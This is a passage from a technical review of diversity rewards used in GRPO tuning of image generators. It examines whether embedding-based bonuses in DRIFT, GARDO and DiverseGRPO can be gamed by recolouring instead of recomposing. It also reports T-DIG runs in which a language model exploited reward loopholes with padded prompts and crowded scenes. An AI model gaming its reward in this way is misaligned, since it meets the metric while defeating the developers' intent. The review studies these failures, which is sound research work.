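This ranking affects training less than it seems to, because GRPO compares pictures only within a group. All four pictures in Set A have the same $d$, so subtracting the average leaves none of them with a bonus, and the same happens in Set B. The bonus's effect on training depends on how the formula scores a picture that differs from the others in its group.

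DRIFT calculates two advantages for each picture, one from the main reward and one from diversity, and adds them:

$$\tilde A_i = A_i + \lambda A_{\text{int},i}$$

The program computes $A_{\text{int}}$ by applying the usual GRPO formula to the diversity values. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.6 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Liu and colleagues separate the two advantages because the scale of the main reward changes during training and differs between reward models, which makes a single fixed weight hard to choose.

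Dividing by the standard deviation, as that formula does, also removes the size of the difference. For example, a group might contain three identical orange pictures and a fourth that is either the same composition in teal, at a cosine distance of 0.2, or a new composition at 0.5. With the teal picture, $d$ is 0.13 for the copies and 0.40 for the fourth picture. With the new composition, the values are 0.33 and 1.00. The second pair of values is 2.5 times the first, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels that factor.

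| Fourth picture | GARDO factor | DiverseGRPO bonus, two clusters | DRIFT diversity advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same composition in teal | 0.2 | 2.00 | +1.73 |
| New composition | 0.5 | 2.00 | +1.73 |

In both rows, the three copies get 0 from GARDO, 1.15 from DiverseGRPO and −0.58 from DRIFT. Only GARDO gives a larger bonus for the new composition than for the recolouring. Under the other two formulas, recolouring one picture in a collapsed group gets the same bonus as recomposing it, so recolouring scores higher overall if it loses less of the main reward.

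When a group contains both kinds of difference, DRIFT no longer scores them equally. With two orange copies, one teal copy and one new composition, its diversity advantages are −0.76, −0.76, −0.15 and +1.68. The new composition gets nearly all the benefit, and the teal picture ends up slightly below average. DiverseGRPO with three clusters would give the teal picture and the new composition 2.00 each, but with two clusters it would probably reward only the new composition. So DRIFT gives large rewards for surface variation mainly in groups that have already lost their structural variation. Starting the bonus early, while the generator still varies its compositions, may keep such groups from becoming common.

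Another part of DRIFT could make surface changes more common among the pictures it trains on. The generator makes twice as many pictures as the group needs, which for Stable Diffusion 1.5 means 16 instead of 8. The program then finds the picture whose nearest neighbours are closest to it in DreamSim distance, and trains on that picture and those neighbours. Suppose 12 of the 16 pictures share one composition and 4 show another. If recolourings lie closer together than different compositions do, all 8 selected pictures will come from the 12. If the program measures diversity within the selected group, as the paper's description suggests, surface differences will then determine which pictures get the bonus.

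The discarded pictures are not penalised either, because pictures outside the training group get no advantage value. A rare composition with a slightly lower reward would normally get a negative one. This may help explain why Liu and colleagues found that the selection step increased diversity, as measured by DreamSim and three other metrics. They did not separate composition from colour in that test.

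### What a cap on the bonus does

DRIFT's main safeguard is to cap the bonus at a maximum $\sigma$, set to 1.0, because Liu and colleagues observe that noisy or low-quality pictures can have exaggerated diversity values. (This $\sigma$ is unrelated to the width in DiverseGRPO.) A grainy, broken picture at a distance of 1.6 from the rest would count as 1.0.

An attractive recolouring never reaches the limit. The pictures in Set A have $d = 0.40$, and the cap leaves that untouched.

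Lowering the cap would not help. At a cap of 1.0, four different compositions, each with $d = 1.00$, have two and a half times the diversity value of the recolourings in Set A. At a cap of 0.4, both sets have 0.40, so recolouring alone earns the maximum bonus. A generator that already varies its colours would then gain no more bonus by adding new compositions, and might lose some of its main reward. If structural changes produce the largest distances, a low cap removes the part of the bonus that only they can earn.

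Liu and colleagues tried a small cap on the diversity reward. The reward reached the cap early in training, and diversity then fell quickly. This result fits the arithmetic, because once every picture reaches the cap, all have the same diversity value and none has an advantage over the others. The experiment shows that a tight cap can make the bonus ineffective, but the researchers tracked only overall diversity, so it doesn't show which kind of variation brought the reward to the cap.

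### DRIFT's theorem about the best generator

*Beyond the Dirac Delta* presents a theorem that, if it held, would remove much of the worry about gaming. According to the theorem, the generators with the highest expected reward plus bonus are exactly those with the highest expected reward alone, whatever the value of $\lambda$. A generator could then gain nothing in the long run by giving up reward for new colours or compositions.

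The argument relies on potential-based reward shaping. At each denoising step, the method pays out the change in a quantity $d$, here the picture's diversity:

$$R_{\text{int}} = \gamma\, d(s_{t+1}) - d(s_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$ (the half-finished picture and its prompt) and $\gamma$ is a discount that can make later rewards count for less. It is like paying a walker for every metre climbed and charging the same rate for every metre descended. The total depends only on the heights at the start and the finish. If every route ends at the same height, the payments can't favour one route over another.

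In DRIFT the routes end at different heights. Liu and colleagues add up the payments over all $T$ steps and, with the diversity of pure noise set to zero, get

$$\gamma^T d(x_0) - d(x_T) = \gamma^T d(x_0)$$

The total is the diversity of the finished picture $x_0$, which varies from picture to picture. This can change which picture wins, as a small example shows. Let $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 1$, and treat $d$ as a fixed property of each picture, as the theorem does.

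| Picture | Main reward | Diversity $d$ | Reward plus bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual picture | 1.00 | 0.1 | 1.05 |
| Recolouring | 0.98 | 0.2 | 1.08 |
| New composition | 0.90 | 0.5 | 1.15 |

The usual picture scores highest on the main reward alone but lowest once the bonus is added, so the theorem does not hold for the reward that DRIFT uses.

The proof fails at the end of the denoising chain. It starts from the Bellman equation, which sets the value of a denoising step equal to its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best step after it. It then subtracts $\lambda d(s)$ from the value of every state $s$ and rearranges the terms into the Bellman equation for the problem with the bonus. The best step stays the same because $d(s)$ doesn't depend on which step the generator takes next. This works as long as another step follows. After the last step, no further reward is possible,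 so the future value of the finished picture $x_0$ is zero with or without the bonus. The proof requires that value to be $-\lambda d(x_0)$ in the problem with the bonus, which would have cancelled the reward for the finished picture's diversity.

Setting $d(x_0)$ to zero for every finished picture would repair the proof, but the shaping rewards would then add up to zero, leaving no bonus. The theorem also applies to a $d$ that depends only on one picture's state, whereas DRIFT's $d$ depends on the other pictures in the group, which change as the generator learns. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025), an earlier paper on language models, uses the same kind of shaping, makes the same claim of invariance, and adds rules against reward hacking.

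Right after the theorem, Liu and colleagues warn that the model "may over-exploit the diversity bonus at the expense of the primary objective", so they introduce the cap rather than rely on the theorem to prevent gaming. They also found that too large a $\lambda$ held back the main reward. Both points could be consistent with the theorem, since a training run may stop long before it reaches the optimum.

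The theorem's failure may even help DRIFT, because DRIFT's bonus can then change the optimum. Without a bonus, the optimum narrows to a single picture as the penalty for straying from the original model approaches zero. A bonus that didn't change the optimum could slow this collapse but not change its end point. The variety that DRIFT's bonus favours may be in colour, composition or both.

Liu and colleagues write that the variety DRIFT adds is "not limited to superficial texture or color changes" and reflects differences in structure and composition. Their evidence is a set of sample pictures in which the rival methods repeat the same animal breeds, poses and backgrounds while DRIFT varies them. These differences count against pure recolouring in the samples, but the researchers chose the samples and did not count how often pose or layout changed across the full output.

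## Which surface changes do image embeddings register?

An embedding model's training determines which differences between images change the embedding and which barely affect it. How far recolouring an image moves its embedding, compared with changing the composition, therefore depends on that training. Few researchers have altered one surface feature at a time and published how far the embedding moved. Most of the evidence compares one kind of change with another.

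### What the training favours

The DINO family learned from pictures without captions. *Rethinking Cross-Generator Image Forgery Detection through DINOv3* (2025) explains that a "student" network learns to match the output of a "teacher" network when the two receive differently altered views of the same picture. The embedding therefore becomes less sensitive to whatever the alterations change. GARDO's bonus uses distances from DINOv3, whose training alterations include rescaling and blur, according to *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026).

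CLIP learned to match pictures with their captions by training on 400 million pairs, so its embedding should respond most to what captions mention, such as the kind of object. *Beyond Object-Level Alignment* (2026) points out that captions rarely describe brightness.

DreamSim, which DiverseGRPO and DRIFT use, combines DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP (an open version of CLIP). Fu, Tamir and colleagues (*DreamSim*, 2023) fine-tuned these models on human judgments of about 20,000 sets of three generated pictures. They kept only sets where everyone agreed on which of two pictures looked more like the third. The pictures in each set showed the same category of thing but differed in pose, colour, number of items and so on. DreamSim should therefore respond to colour about as much as people's first impressions do.

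Inception features come from a network trained to sort photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a large labelled collection, so they respond mainly to whatever helps distinguish those categories.

LPIPS compares the activity that two pictures produce in several layers of an image network, position by position, and averages the weighted differences (Trinh, Rothenberger and colleagues, *CLPIPS*, 2026). It does not reduce each picture to a single list of numbers. It should register a moved object as well as a recoloured one.

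### Colour

Fu and colleagues removed one property at a time from their sets of three pictures and checked whether DreamSim still rated the same picture as closer to the reference. Mirroring the reference changed the fewest results, while removing colour, shading or structure changed more. DreamSim distances therefore depend partly on colour, but this test doesn't measure how far apart an orange astronaut and a teal one would be.

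The same researchers took 10,000 random sets of three photographs and compared each measure's choices with those of a colour histogram, which records only how much of each colour a picture contains. DreamSim agreed with the histogram less often than LPIPS did, but more often than DINO or OpenCLIP, two of the models it was built from. Relative to other changes, recolouring should therefore earn a larger diversity bonus under DreamSim than under those two models.

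DINO and CLIP also differ in how they respond to surface changes. *Data or Language Supervision* (2025) searched a large collection for pairs of pictures with a similarity score above 0.8 in one model and below 0.5 in the other. CLIP tended to group pictures of the same type of object even when their styles differed, while DINO was more sensitive to colour schemes. These pairs were selected for strong disagreement between the models, and their subjects and poses vary too, so they can't show how far recolouring alone moves an embedding.

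*Embedding Shift Dissection on CLIP* (2025) tested CLIP more directly by altering pictures and measuring how far their embeddings moved. Random colour changes moved the embeddings more than mirroring, a perspective warp, or a change in brightness and contrast. A diversity bonus based on CLIP can therefore reward a new hue more than a mild geometric change. But a perspective warp only bends an existing picture, and a new pose or camera angle might move the embedding much further.

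Some colour changes probably raise a diversity bonus more than others. In an early test, *VLM's Eye Examination* (2024) found that CLIP distinguished reds and blues better than greens. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) used coloured spheres to compare the arrangement of colours in eleven vision models with the way people group colours. The correlation was 0.58 for the base version of DINOv2 and 0.56 for the base version of CLIP. Both embeddings therefore preserve colour differences when the shape stays the same, though in DINOv2 the agreement with people weakens in the later layers.

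*On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* (2026) summarises a study of more than 50 vision models in which the models' thresholds for telling colours apart matched human thresholds only weakly. A generator might therefore earn a diversity bonus for colour shifts that people barely see, or little bonus for shifts they see at once.

No recolouring test of DINOv3 appears to have been published. *4DCodeBench* (2026) describes DINOv3 as not overly sensitive to small shifts in light and colour, but gives this as a reason for using the model to compare videos, not as a measured result.

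### Background

Changing an image's background can earn a larger diversity bonus than changing its subject. In *NearID*, Cvejic, Abdal and colleagues (2026) took pictures of one object against two different backgrounds, then made a copy of one picture with a similar but distinct object on the same background. An embedding passed a trial if it placed the two pictures of the same object closer together than the two pictures with the same background.

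CLIP passed 21% of the trials and DINOv2 passed 35%. In the rest, changing the background moved the pictures' embeddings at least as far apart as changing the object did. A bonus based on either embedding could therefore be larger for one teapot in two kitchens than for two similar teapots in one kitchen.

Pictures of the same object could differ in viewpoint as well as background. To separate the two effects, Cvejic and colleagues removed the backgrounds and repeated the test. The share of objects that passed every trial rose by 41 percentage points for CLIP and 43 for DINOv2, so the backgrounds caused much of the original failure. The change of viewpoint probably explains part of the rest.

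*GIRL* (2026), a paper on simulated robot control, makes nearly the opposite claim about DINOv2. It argues that the embedding changes little with the background and sharply with the foreground figure's posture because the model's attention concentrates on the foreground. The *NearID* result is stronger evidence because it compares the distances directly, though DINOv2 may respond differently to an animated figure in a simulator than to a household object. *Evaluating The Robustness of Self-Supervised Representations to Background/Foreground Removal* (2023) also suggests that DINOv2 registers a good deal of background. The model's embeddings of the centres of photographs alone and of their backgrounds alone had a similarity of 0.77, where the maximum is 1.

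The size of the diversity bonus for a new background probably depends on the subject. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) used an image editor to place objects from 33 categories in front of 20 kinds of background, then tested how accurately CLIP classified the objects. Accuracy fell by about 24 points on average, but hardly at all for some categories and by more than 50 points for others. Flaws in the editing may explain part of the drop, and accuracy is only a rough guide to the distance between embeddings.

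Fu and colleagues tested DreamSim by replacing either the background or the foreground with random noise. Noise in the background changed fewer of DreamSim's choices than noise in the foreground. A new background may therefore get a smaller diversity bonus with DreamSim than with CLIP or DINOv2, though nobody seems to have run the *NearID* test on DreamSim.

### Texture, weather and style

In the experiment that tested random colour changes, blurring a picture moved CLIP's embedding more than mirroring or warping it did. DINOv3 may respond less to blur, because its training included blurred views. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* gives this some indirect support, since its DINOv3-based detector of AI-made pictures withstood blur and added noise better than rival detectors did. But a detector can keep working even when the embedding moves, so this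 result doesn't measure how much GARDO would reward grain or blur.

*A paired synthetic construction-site image dataset for robust computer vision* (2026) provides the closest thing to a DINOv3 distance for a surface change. It re-rendered photographs of building sites with rain, snow, fog or darkness, and kept only versions with a DINOv3 similarity of at least 0.85 to the original. In 3,109 scenes, every version met this threshold. A scene can therefore go from day to night with a DINOv3 distance of at most 0.15. If that were the distance to an image's nearest neighbour, GARDO would multiply the image's advantage by at most 0.15. The limit comes from the paper's filter, which discarded versions with larger distances, so the typical distance could be larger.

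There is even less evidence on style. The image pairs in *Data or Language Supervision* suggest that turning a photograph into a comic would increase a CLIP-based diversity bonus only a little if the object stayed recognisable.

### How structural changes compare

Surface changes can also become attractive to a generator because structural changes add so little to its diversity bonus. *Same Space or Not* (2026) tested image embeddings on 1,000 puzzles, each with four views of a scene, one of which contradicted the others because of an edit such as swapping, moving or deleting an object. The view whose embedding was least similar to the other three was taken as the answer. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time, but versions of CLIP scored between 19% and 22%, and versions of DINOv2 between 17% and 18%. When the edit swapped objects, no version of either model exceeded 10%.

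Ordinary differences between the views usually moved these embeddings more than the edit did. A generator might therefore earn a very small diversity bonus for rearranging the objects in a scene. It would earn more for changing the viewpoint, although both changes are structural.

Changes unrelated to the subject can affect an image embedding more than a change of subject does. Kargın (2026), in *Which Dwarf Is This?*, collected photographs of 306 small bronze dwarves in Wrocław and searched for the closest match to each photograph, excluding pictures by the same photographer. The closest match showed the wrong statue in 46% of searches with CLIP, 18% with DINOv2 and 15% with DINOv3. These figures don't isolate surface variation, because light, camera and viewpoint all differ between photographers.

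The table includes only tests of a single surface change. A blank cell means no work described here measured that combination.

| Embedding | Colour | Background | Texture | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | Removing it alters more choices than mirroring does | Noise here alters fewer choices than noise in the foreground | | |
| DINO | More sensitive to colour schemes than CLIP | | | |
| DINOv2 | Keeps differences between coloured spheres | Outweighs a similar new object in 65% of trials, with viewpoint also free to change | | |
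| DINOv3 | | | | |
| CLIP | Random changes move it more than mirroring does | Outweighs a similar new object in 79% of trials, with viewpoint also free to change | Blur moves it more than mirroring does | Groups objects of one type across styles |
| Inception | | | | |
| LPIPS | Follows colour histograms more closely than DreamSim | | | |

The empty DINOv3 row matters most for GARDO, which relies on that embedding.

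### One score, different similarities

Friedman and Dieng's work could not fill any of the table's cells for Inception, but it shows how much the choice of features changes a Vendi Score. They calculated the score from both Inception features and raw pixels. For pictures of cats, the main differences corresponded to breed with Inception features and to lightness, darkness and colour with raw pixels.

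The two versions also ranked the categories in CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, differently. Pixel diversity was highest for categories such as aquarium fish, which vary in colour, brightness and orientation, and lowest for categories such as cockroaches, which are often shown against white. Inception diversity was low for castles and high for clocks and keyboards, perhaps because clocks and keyboards are harder for the network to classify. A generator that recoloured one cat would probably score well on pixel diversity but might gain much less on Inception diversity, unless the new colour made the cat look like another breed.

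An image set's Vendi Score depends on which features the similarity measure compares. For example, four triangles in four colours have a score of 4 if similarity depends only on colour and 1 if it depends only on shape.

Under the earlier rule, which counts a shared shape or a shared colour as half a match, the score rises when colour varies independently of shape. Two identical red triangles and two identical blue squares score 2. Changing one triangle to blue and one square to red raises the score to 2.83, although the set still has two shapes and two colours. A generator with only two compositions could therefore raise its score by drawing each in both colour schemes.

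Pasarkar and Dieng (2024), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, repeated the shape and colour test with a whole family of scores. Each has an order $q$, which sets how much weight rare items get:

$$\text{VS}_q = \exp\left(\frac{1}{1-q}\log\sum_i \lambda_i^q\right)$$

The sum runs over the nonzero eigenvalues. As $q$ approaches 1, the score becomes the ordinary Vendi Score, and at infinite order it is 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue. Pasarkar and Dieng found that making colour independent of shape raised the score at every order they tested except infinity. The infinite-order score was also less sensitive to small differences within a class.

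Whether recolourings score higher than new compositions can depend on the order. The scores below use the eigenvalues given earlier for Set A and Set B, in which each composition appeared twice.

| Order $q$ | Set A: four recolourings | Set B: two compositions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.65 | 1.97 |
| 0.5 | 2.54 | 1.87 |
| 1 | 1.80 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 1.37 | 1.60 |
| Infinite | 1.18 | 1.33 |

Pasarkar and Dieng recommend orders from 0.1 to 0.5 for measuring diversity because low orders are sensitive to rare items. In this example, low orders also magnify the small differences between recolourings, so at order 0.1 four versions of one composition count as nearly four distinct pictures. The gap is smaller if Set B contains near-copies instead of exact duplicates. With a similarity of 0.95 between near-copies, Set B scores 2.46 at order 0.5, just below Set A. At order 2 and above, Set B scores higher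 than Set A in both cases.

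## What have training runs with diversity rewards shown?

Training against a diversity score can raise the score in unwanted ways, and the clearest evidence comes from a system that doesn't tune an image generator. In runs that tune image generators, other measures of diversity usually rise too, though sometimes by much less. None of these runs compared changes in colour with changes in composition.

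### A language model rewarded for variety

In T-DIG, Khanuja and colleagues train a language model with GRPO and keep the image generator fixed. They give the language model a prompt and an aspect to vary, such as artistic style, and it writes four new prompts. The generator produces one image from each, starting all four from the same random noise. The reward applies to the whole set.

The diversity reward is a Vendi Score computed with TPIPS, a model that judges how alike two pictures are in one named aspect. If the aspect is lighting, two pictures with the same lighting get similar embeddings even if they show different animals. Khanuja and colleagues rescale the score for four pictures so that it runs from 0 to 1:

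$$D = \frac{\text{VS} - 1}{4 - 1}$$

They trained the language model first with this reward alone and then with one more penalty at a time, using the generator FLUX.2 klein:

| Reward | Diversity | Prompt match | Human-preference score | Words per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.333 | 0.865 | 12.34 | 18 |
| Diversity alone | 0.617 | 0.228 | 1.44 | 90 |
| With prompt-match penalty | 0.458 | 0.857 | 11.64 | 123 |
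| With length penalty as well | 0.475 | 0.845 | 11.38 | 34 |
| With preference penalty as well | 0.454 | 0.849 | 12.35 | 29 |

When only diversity was rewarded, the score rose from 2.0 distinct pictures out of four to about 2.9, but prompt match collapsed. The first penalty, which applies when a picture matches its prompt less well than the generator's ordinary pictures do, restored prompt match. But the language model then wrote prompts averaging 123 words, full of unrequested details that the penalty didn't catch.

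A length penalty cut the prompts to 34 words, and the language model began using the caption trick described earlier, which presumably lets the rest of the picture stray further without a penalty. With the preference penalty added, the pictures also had to match the prompt and look good, and diversity ended at 0.454, so less than half of the original gain remained.

Another loophole appeared when training went on for too long. The language model began adding several people to a scene or crowding it with detail. Khanuja and colleagues don't explain why this raised the score, but each additional person probably adds another way for the pictures to differ.

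These runs show that GRPO training can lead to shortcuts that raise a diversity score, and that closing one loophole can expose another. They don't show a generator recolouring a single composition. Adding people changes the number of objects, so it is structural variation, though of an unwanted kind. TPIPS also gives recolouring little or no credit unless the requested aspect involves colour or overall appearance. An ordinary embedding bonus creates different incentives.

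T-DIG could not consistently make structural changes to camera angle and framing, and Khanuja and colleagues say better prompts alone cannot fix this. The shared starting noise may contribute, since starting noise largely determines layout in SDXL. If so, a language model rewarded for overall variety might be able to vary colour more easily than framing.

In the same paper, CADS produced more overall variety than T-DIG but less of the variety users had requested, at least according to TPIPS. CADS adds noise to the generator's encoding of the prompt and needs no training. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, its rescaled Vendi Score with DreamSim embeddings was 0.520, compared with 0.469 for T-DIG. On TPIPS, which measured variety in the requested aspects, CADS scored 0.284 and T-DIG 0.346. T-DIG had trained on TPIPS, so that comparison favours it.

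### DRIFT's gains beyond its own metric

DRIFT tunes the generator itself and gives a bonus for DreamSim distance. Liu and colleagues report its results with DreamSim and with three held-out diversity metrics, which they did not use as rewards. These are the mean distance between CLIP embeddings, the Vendi Score, and recall, which estimates how much of the original generator's range the tuned generator still covers.

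The most revealing comparison is with Nabla-GFlowNet, a tuning method without a diversity bonus. It trains the generator to keep producing the original range of pictures, with high-reward pictures appearing more often. For Stable Diffusion 1.5 tuned on PickScore, the results were:

| Measure | Original generator | Plain GRPO | Nabla-GFlowNet | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim distance | 0.748 | 0.380 | 0.419 | 0.570 |
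| CLIP distance | 0.268 | 0.111 | 0.109 | 0.143 |
| Vendi Score | 79.0 | 36.9 | 44.2 | 44.9 |
| Recall | 1.000 | 0.199 | 0.296 | 0.297 |

DRIFT's DreamSim distance is 36% higher than Nabla-GFlowNet's, and its CLIP distance is 31% higher. Its Vendi Score is only 1.5% higher, and the difference in recall is far smaller than the reported spread. Even matching Nabla-GFlowNet's variety would be notable, because DRIFT also reached a much higher main reward, 0.919 against 0.557.

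By the table's figures, DRIFT recovered 52% of the DreamSim distance lost under plain GRPO, but only 20% of the lost CLIP distance and 19% of the lost Vendi Score. Nabla-GFlowNet recovered 10% of the DreamSim distance, none of the CLIP distance and 17% of the Vendi Score. The DreamSim bonus therefore seems to have restored much more DreamSim distance than Nabla-GFlowNet did, but hardly any more of the Vendi Score.

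With HPSv2 as the main reward, DRIFT scored higher than DiverseGRPO on one diversity metric, DreamSim distance (0.574 versus 0.489), but lower on another, the Vendi Score (45.9 versus 48.7).

Gaming could produce results like these. If the generator learned changes that affect DreamSim strongly and other measures weakly, its DreamSim score would rise fastest. Some of those changes could be in colour, since DreamSim is more sensitive to colour than some of the models it combines.

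But mean pairwise distance and the Vendi Score can grow at different rates even with the same embedding and no gaming. Suppose half the pictures show one composition and half show another, with no variation within each half. If the cosine distance between the two compositions doubles from 0.3 to 0.6, the mean pairwise distance also doubles. The Vendi Score rises by only 21%, from 1.53 to 1.84, because there are still just two kinds of picture.

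The reported Vendi Scores also seem to be calculated on pictures pooled from more than one prompt. Liu and colleagues generated 40 pictures for each of 40 prompts, and a score for 40 pictures can't exceed 40, so values such as 44.9 must include pictures from several prompts. A pooled score also rises with differences between prompts. If the 40 prompts were completely unrelated, a generator that always drew the same picture for a given prompt could still score 40. A small difference in the pooled score is therefore weak evidence of how much the pictures for a single prompt vary.

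Recall has a different limitation. It compares the tuned generator's images with the original generator's, so a good composition that the original almost never produced may not increase recall.

A rise in the held-out metrics wouldn't rule out gaming. CLIP distance is not an independent check because DreamSim includes CLIP. Random colour changes also move CLIP embeddings, so a generator could raise both its DreamSim and CLIP scores by recolouring its pictures.

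Liu and colleagues repeated the tests with more prompts, which makes the results less dependent on the choice of prompts. On 100 prompts, DRIFT no longer trailed DiverseGRPO, with a Vendi Score of 65.6 against 62.2. The gap between diversity measures remained in the comparison with Nabla-GFlowNet, where DRIFT's DreamSim distance was again 36% higher but its Vendi Score and recall were each only about 1% higher. The two methods' main rewards were much closer than before, at 0.939 and 0.891, so a difference in reward is less likely to explain the pattern.

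DRIFT's pictures were also further from the original generator's than Nabla-GFlowNet's were. Their Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the distributions of Inception features in two collections, was 22.1, against 19.0 for Nabla-GFlowNet. DRIFT's additional DreamSim distance therefore didn't come from being closer to the original output, but it's unclear from these scores whether the new variety was in colour or composition.

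The pattern doesn't hold for every generator and reward. In a test on 200 prompts with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium as the generator and HPSv2 as the reward, DRIFT's DreamSim distance was 31% higher than Nabla-GFlowNet's and its Vendi Score was 46% higher. Its CLIP distance and recall were also higher. If DRIFT games DreamSim, it does so either only in some settings or in ways that also raise the other metrics.

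DRIFT combines its bonus with two other changes, a selection step that trains on similar pictures and random noise added to the prompt's encoding. An experiment on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with PickScore tested these parts separately and together. These are the improvements over the baseline:

| Parts used | DreamSim | CLIP | Vendi Score | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus alone | 50% | 29% | 22% | 49% |
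| Bonus and selection | 65% | 59% | 28% | 49% |
| All three | 84% | 87% | 31% | 50% |

The bonus alone raised recall almost as much as it raised DreamSim diversity, which is evidence that it did more than exploit DreamSim. Adding the other two parts raised DreamSim diversity considerably further but barely raised recall. They may have helped the generator vary pictures within the range it had already regained, or led it to new kinds of picture outside the original range. Recall cannot distinguish between these two possibilities.

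### GARDO and DiverseGRPO

He et al. tested their diversity bonus by running GARDO with and without it. When the main reward came from GenEval, an automatic test of features such as object counts, positions and colours, the diversity score was 19.98 without the bonus and 24.95 with it. The original generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, scored 21.84 before tuning, so tuning with the bonus increased its measured variety.

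The evaluation uses the same DINOv3 embeddings as the bonus, but it averages the distances between all pairs in sets of four images and takes its 200 prompts from a separate collection, DrawBench. The effect therefore holds for new prompts and a different diversity formula, but He and colleagues report no diversity score from a different embedding.

The generator did not gain its extra distance by drawing broken or irrelevant pictures. With the bonus, its GenEval score stayed at 0.95, a measure of prompt match rose from 28.6 to 29.4, and a human-preference score rose from 8.61 to 9.27. However, either attractive recolourings or attractive new compositions could give these results.

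GARDO did not always exceed the original generator's diversity. Its gain was smaller in another test, where the main reward checked whether the generator could draw legible text. The bonus raised diversity from 19.89 to 21.60, just short of the original generator's 21.84. When He and colleagues applied GARDO to DiffusionNFT, a different tuning algorithm, diversity reached only 14.57, better than the 11.78 of plain DiffusionNFT but far below the original.

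The DRIFT paper offers a partial independent check on GARDO, which Liu and colleagues trained themselves and measured with DreamSim, CLIP, the Vendi Score and recall. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with PickScore, GARDO scored higher than plain GRPO by 18% on DreamSim distance, 22% on CLIP distance and 19% on the Vendi Score. Recall doubled from 0.069 to 0.139. These gains are more even than DRIFT's on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which makes a trick that works only on DINOv3 less likely. However, they reflect the whole method, including its selective penalty for straying from the reference model, so the diversity bonus may not account for all of them.

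DiverseGRPO (Liu and colleagues) uses DreamSim both to compute its diversity bonus and to measure its main diversity result. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with PickScore as the reward, it raised the DreamSim distance from 0.128 under plain GRPO to 0.152, a gain of 19%. With FLUX.1-dev, or with HPSv3 as the reward, the gain was 14%.

The DiverseGRPO paper also compares the tuned generator's pictures with the original's. The Fréchet Inception Distance fell from 56.2 to 43.1, so the output stayed closer to the original range. The average SSIM, which compares two pictures patch by patch, rose from 0.170 to 0.214. Since SSIM depends on where things are in the picture, the rise may mean that DiverseGRPO preserved more of the original layouts.

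These improvements can't be credited to the bonus alone, because the plain GRPO run also lacked DiverseGRPO's penalty on the early denoising steps. That penalty pulls the generator towards the original model and would be expected to improve both measures by itself. When Liu and colleagues tested the parts separately, the penalty alone increased diversity and adding the bonus increased it further. They plotted only overall diversity, so the test doesn't show whether the bonus added new layouts or new colours.

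The elephant example is the best documented case of a bonus preserving a structural change, but one prompt isn't enough to estimate how often that happens.

### Rewards that measure the intended variety

A diversity reward is much harder to game when its distances measure exactly the variety that developers want. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* tests such a case with a policy that moves a point across a square and earns a reward depending on where it stops. The square has four equally good areas. The method, DARS, divides each reward $R_i$ by the local density $\rho_i$, which is roughly the number of outcomes in the group that lie close to this one, including itself:

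$$\tilde R_i = \frac{R_i}{\rho_i}, \qquad \rho_i = \sum_j \exp\left(-\frac{\|y_i - y_j\|^2}{2h^2}\right)$$

Here $y_i$ is the outcome's position and $h$ sets how close two outcomes must be to count as neighbours. Plain GRPO always stopped in the same area. With DARS, the policy stopped in each of the four areas 24% to 26% of the time. The policy can reduce the density only by stopping somewhere else, so this task gives it no surface feature to vary.

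The paper then uses DARS to train a language model that rewrites prompts for a fixed image generator. DARS now compares image embeddings instead of positions on the square, and it can again reward the wrong kind of difference. For example, a group might contain three identical orange pictures and a fourth that is either the same composition in teal, at a cosine distance of 0.2, or a new composition, at 0.5 (the invented distances used earlier). With $h = 0.2$, the copies have a density of about 3 and the fourth picture has a density of about 1 in either case, so it could lose about two thirds of its main reward and still score as well as a copy.

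With a larger $h$ of 0.6, the teal picture could lose only 24% of its main reward before falling behind the copies, while the new composition could lose 46%. DARS can therefore favour new compositions if $h$ is large enough and the embedding places them further apart than recolourings. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* measures the variety of its pictures with DINOv2, in which a new background often counts for more than a similar new object, so a higher variety score would not establish that composition had changed.

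Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, avoid embedding distances by listing the wanted kinds of picture in advance. Their method, MultiMaxPO, scores every picture for each kind $d$, takes the best score in the set for each kind, and adds these maxima together:

$$G_k = \sum_{d=1}^{D} w_d \max_{x_i \in S_k} r_d(x_i)$$

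$S_k$ is a set of $k$ pictures, $r_d$ is the score for kind $d$, and $w_d$ is its weight. Suppose the wanted kinds are red and blue, each with a weight of 1. A red picture scores 0.9 for red and 0.1 for blue, and a blue picture has the opposite scores. Two red pictures total 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0, while one red and one blue total 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8. A second red picture adds nothing unless it is redder than the first.

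The objective favours rare kinds for the same reason. If every picture belongs to exactly one kind, and kind $d$ makes up a share $q_d$ of the output, the chance that $k$ pictures include at least one of kind $d$ is $1 - (1 - q_d)^k$. With equal weights and $k$ above 1, the expected total is highest when all kinds are equally common.

Onoda and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with seven kinds of colouring: red, green, blue, warm, cool, bright grey or white, and dark grey or black. A fixed formula divides each pixel between the seven and averages the result over the picture, so the seven scores always add up to 1. During training they multiplied each colour score by PickScore to discourage ugly pictures.

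Coverage was measured by generating 12 pictures for each new prompt, taking the best score for each colour, and averaging those scores. Twelve identical pictures would have a coverage of 1/7, or 0.143. The original generator had 0.236, plain GRPO 0.227 and MultiMaxPO 0.370. Plain GRPO did not improve coverage because it scores each picture separately, and a picture that gains in one colour loses in the others.

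Colour was the declared goal, so this result isn't gaming. But it shows that GRPO-style training can teach a generator to spread its pictures across colours when the reward depends on the whole set, so a generator could probably learn the same behaviour from an embedding bonus that responds strongly enough to colour.

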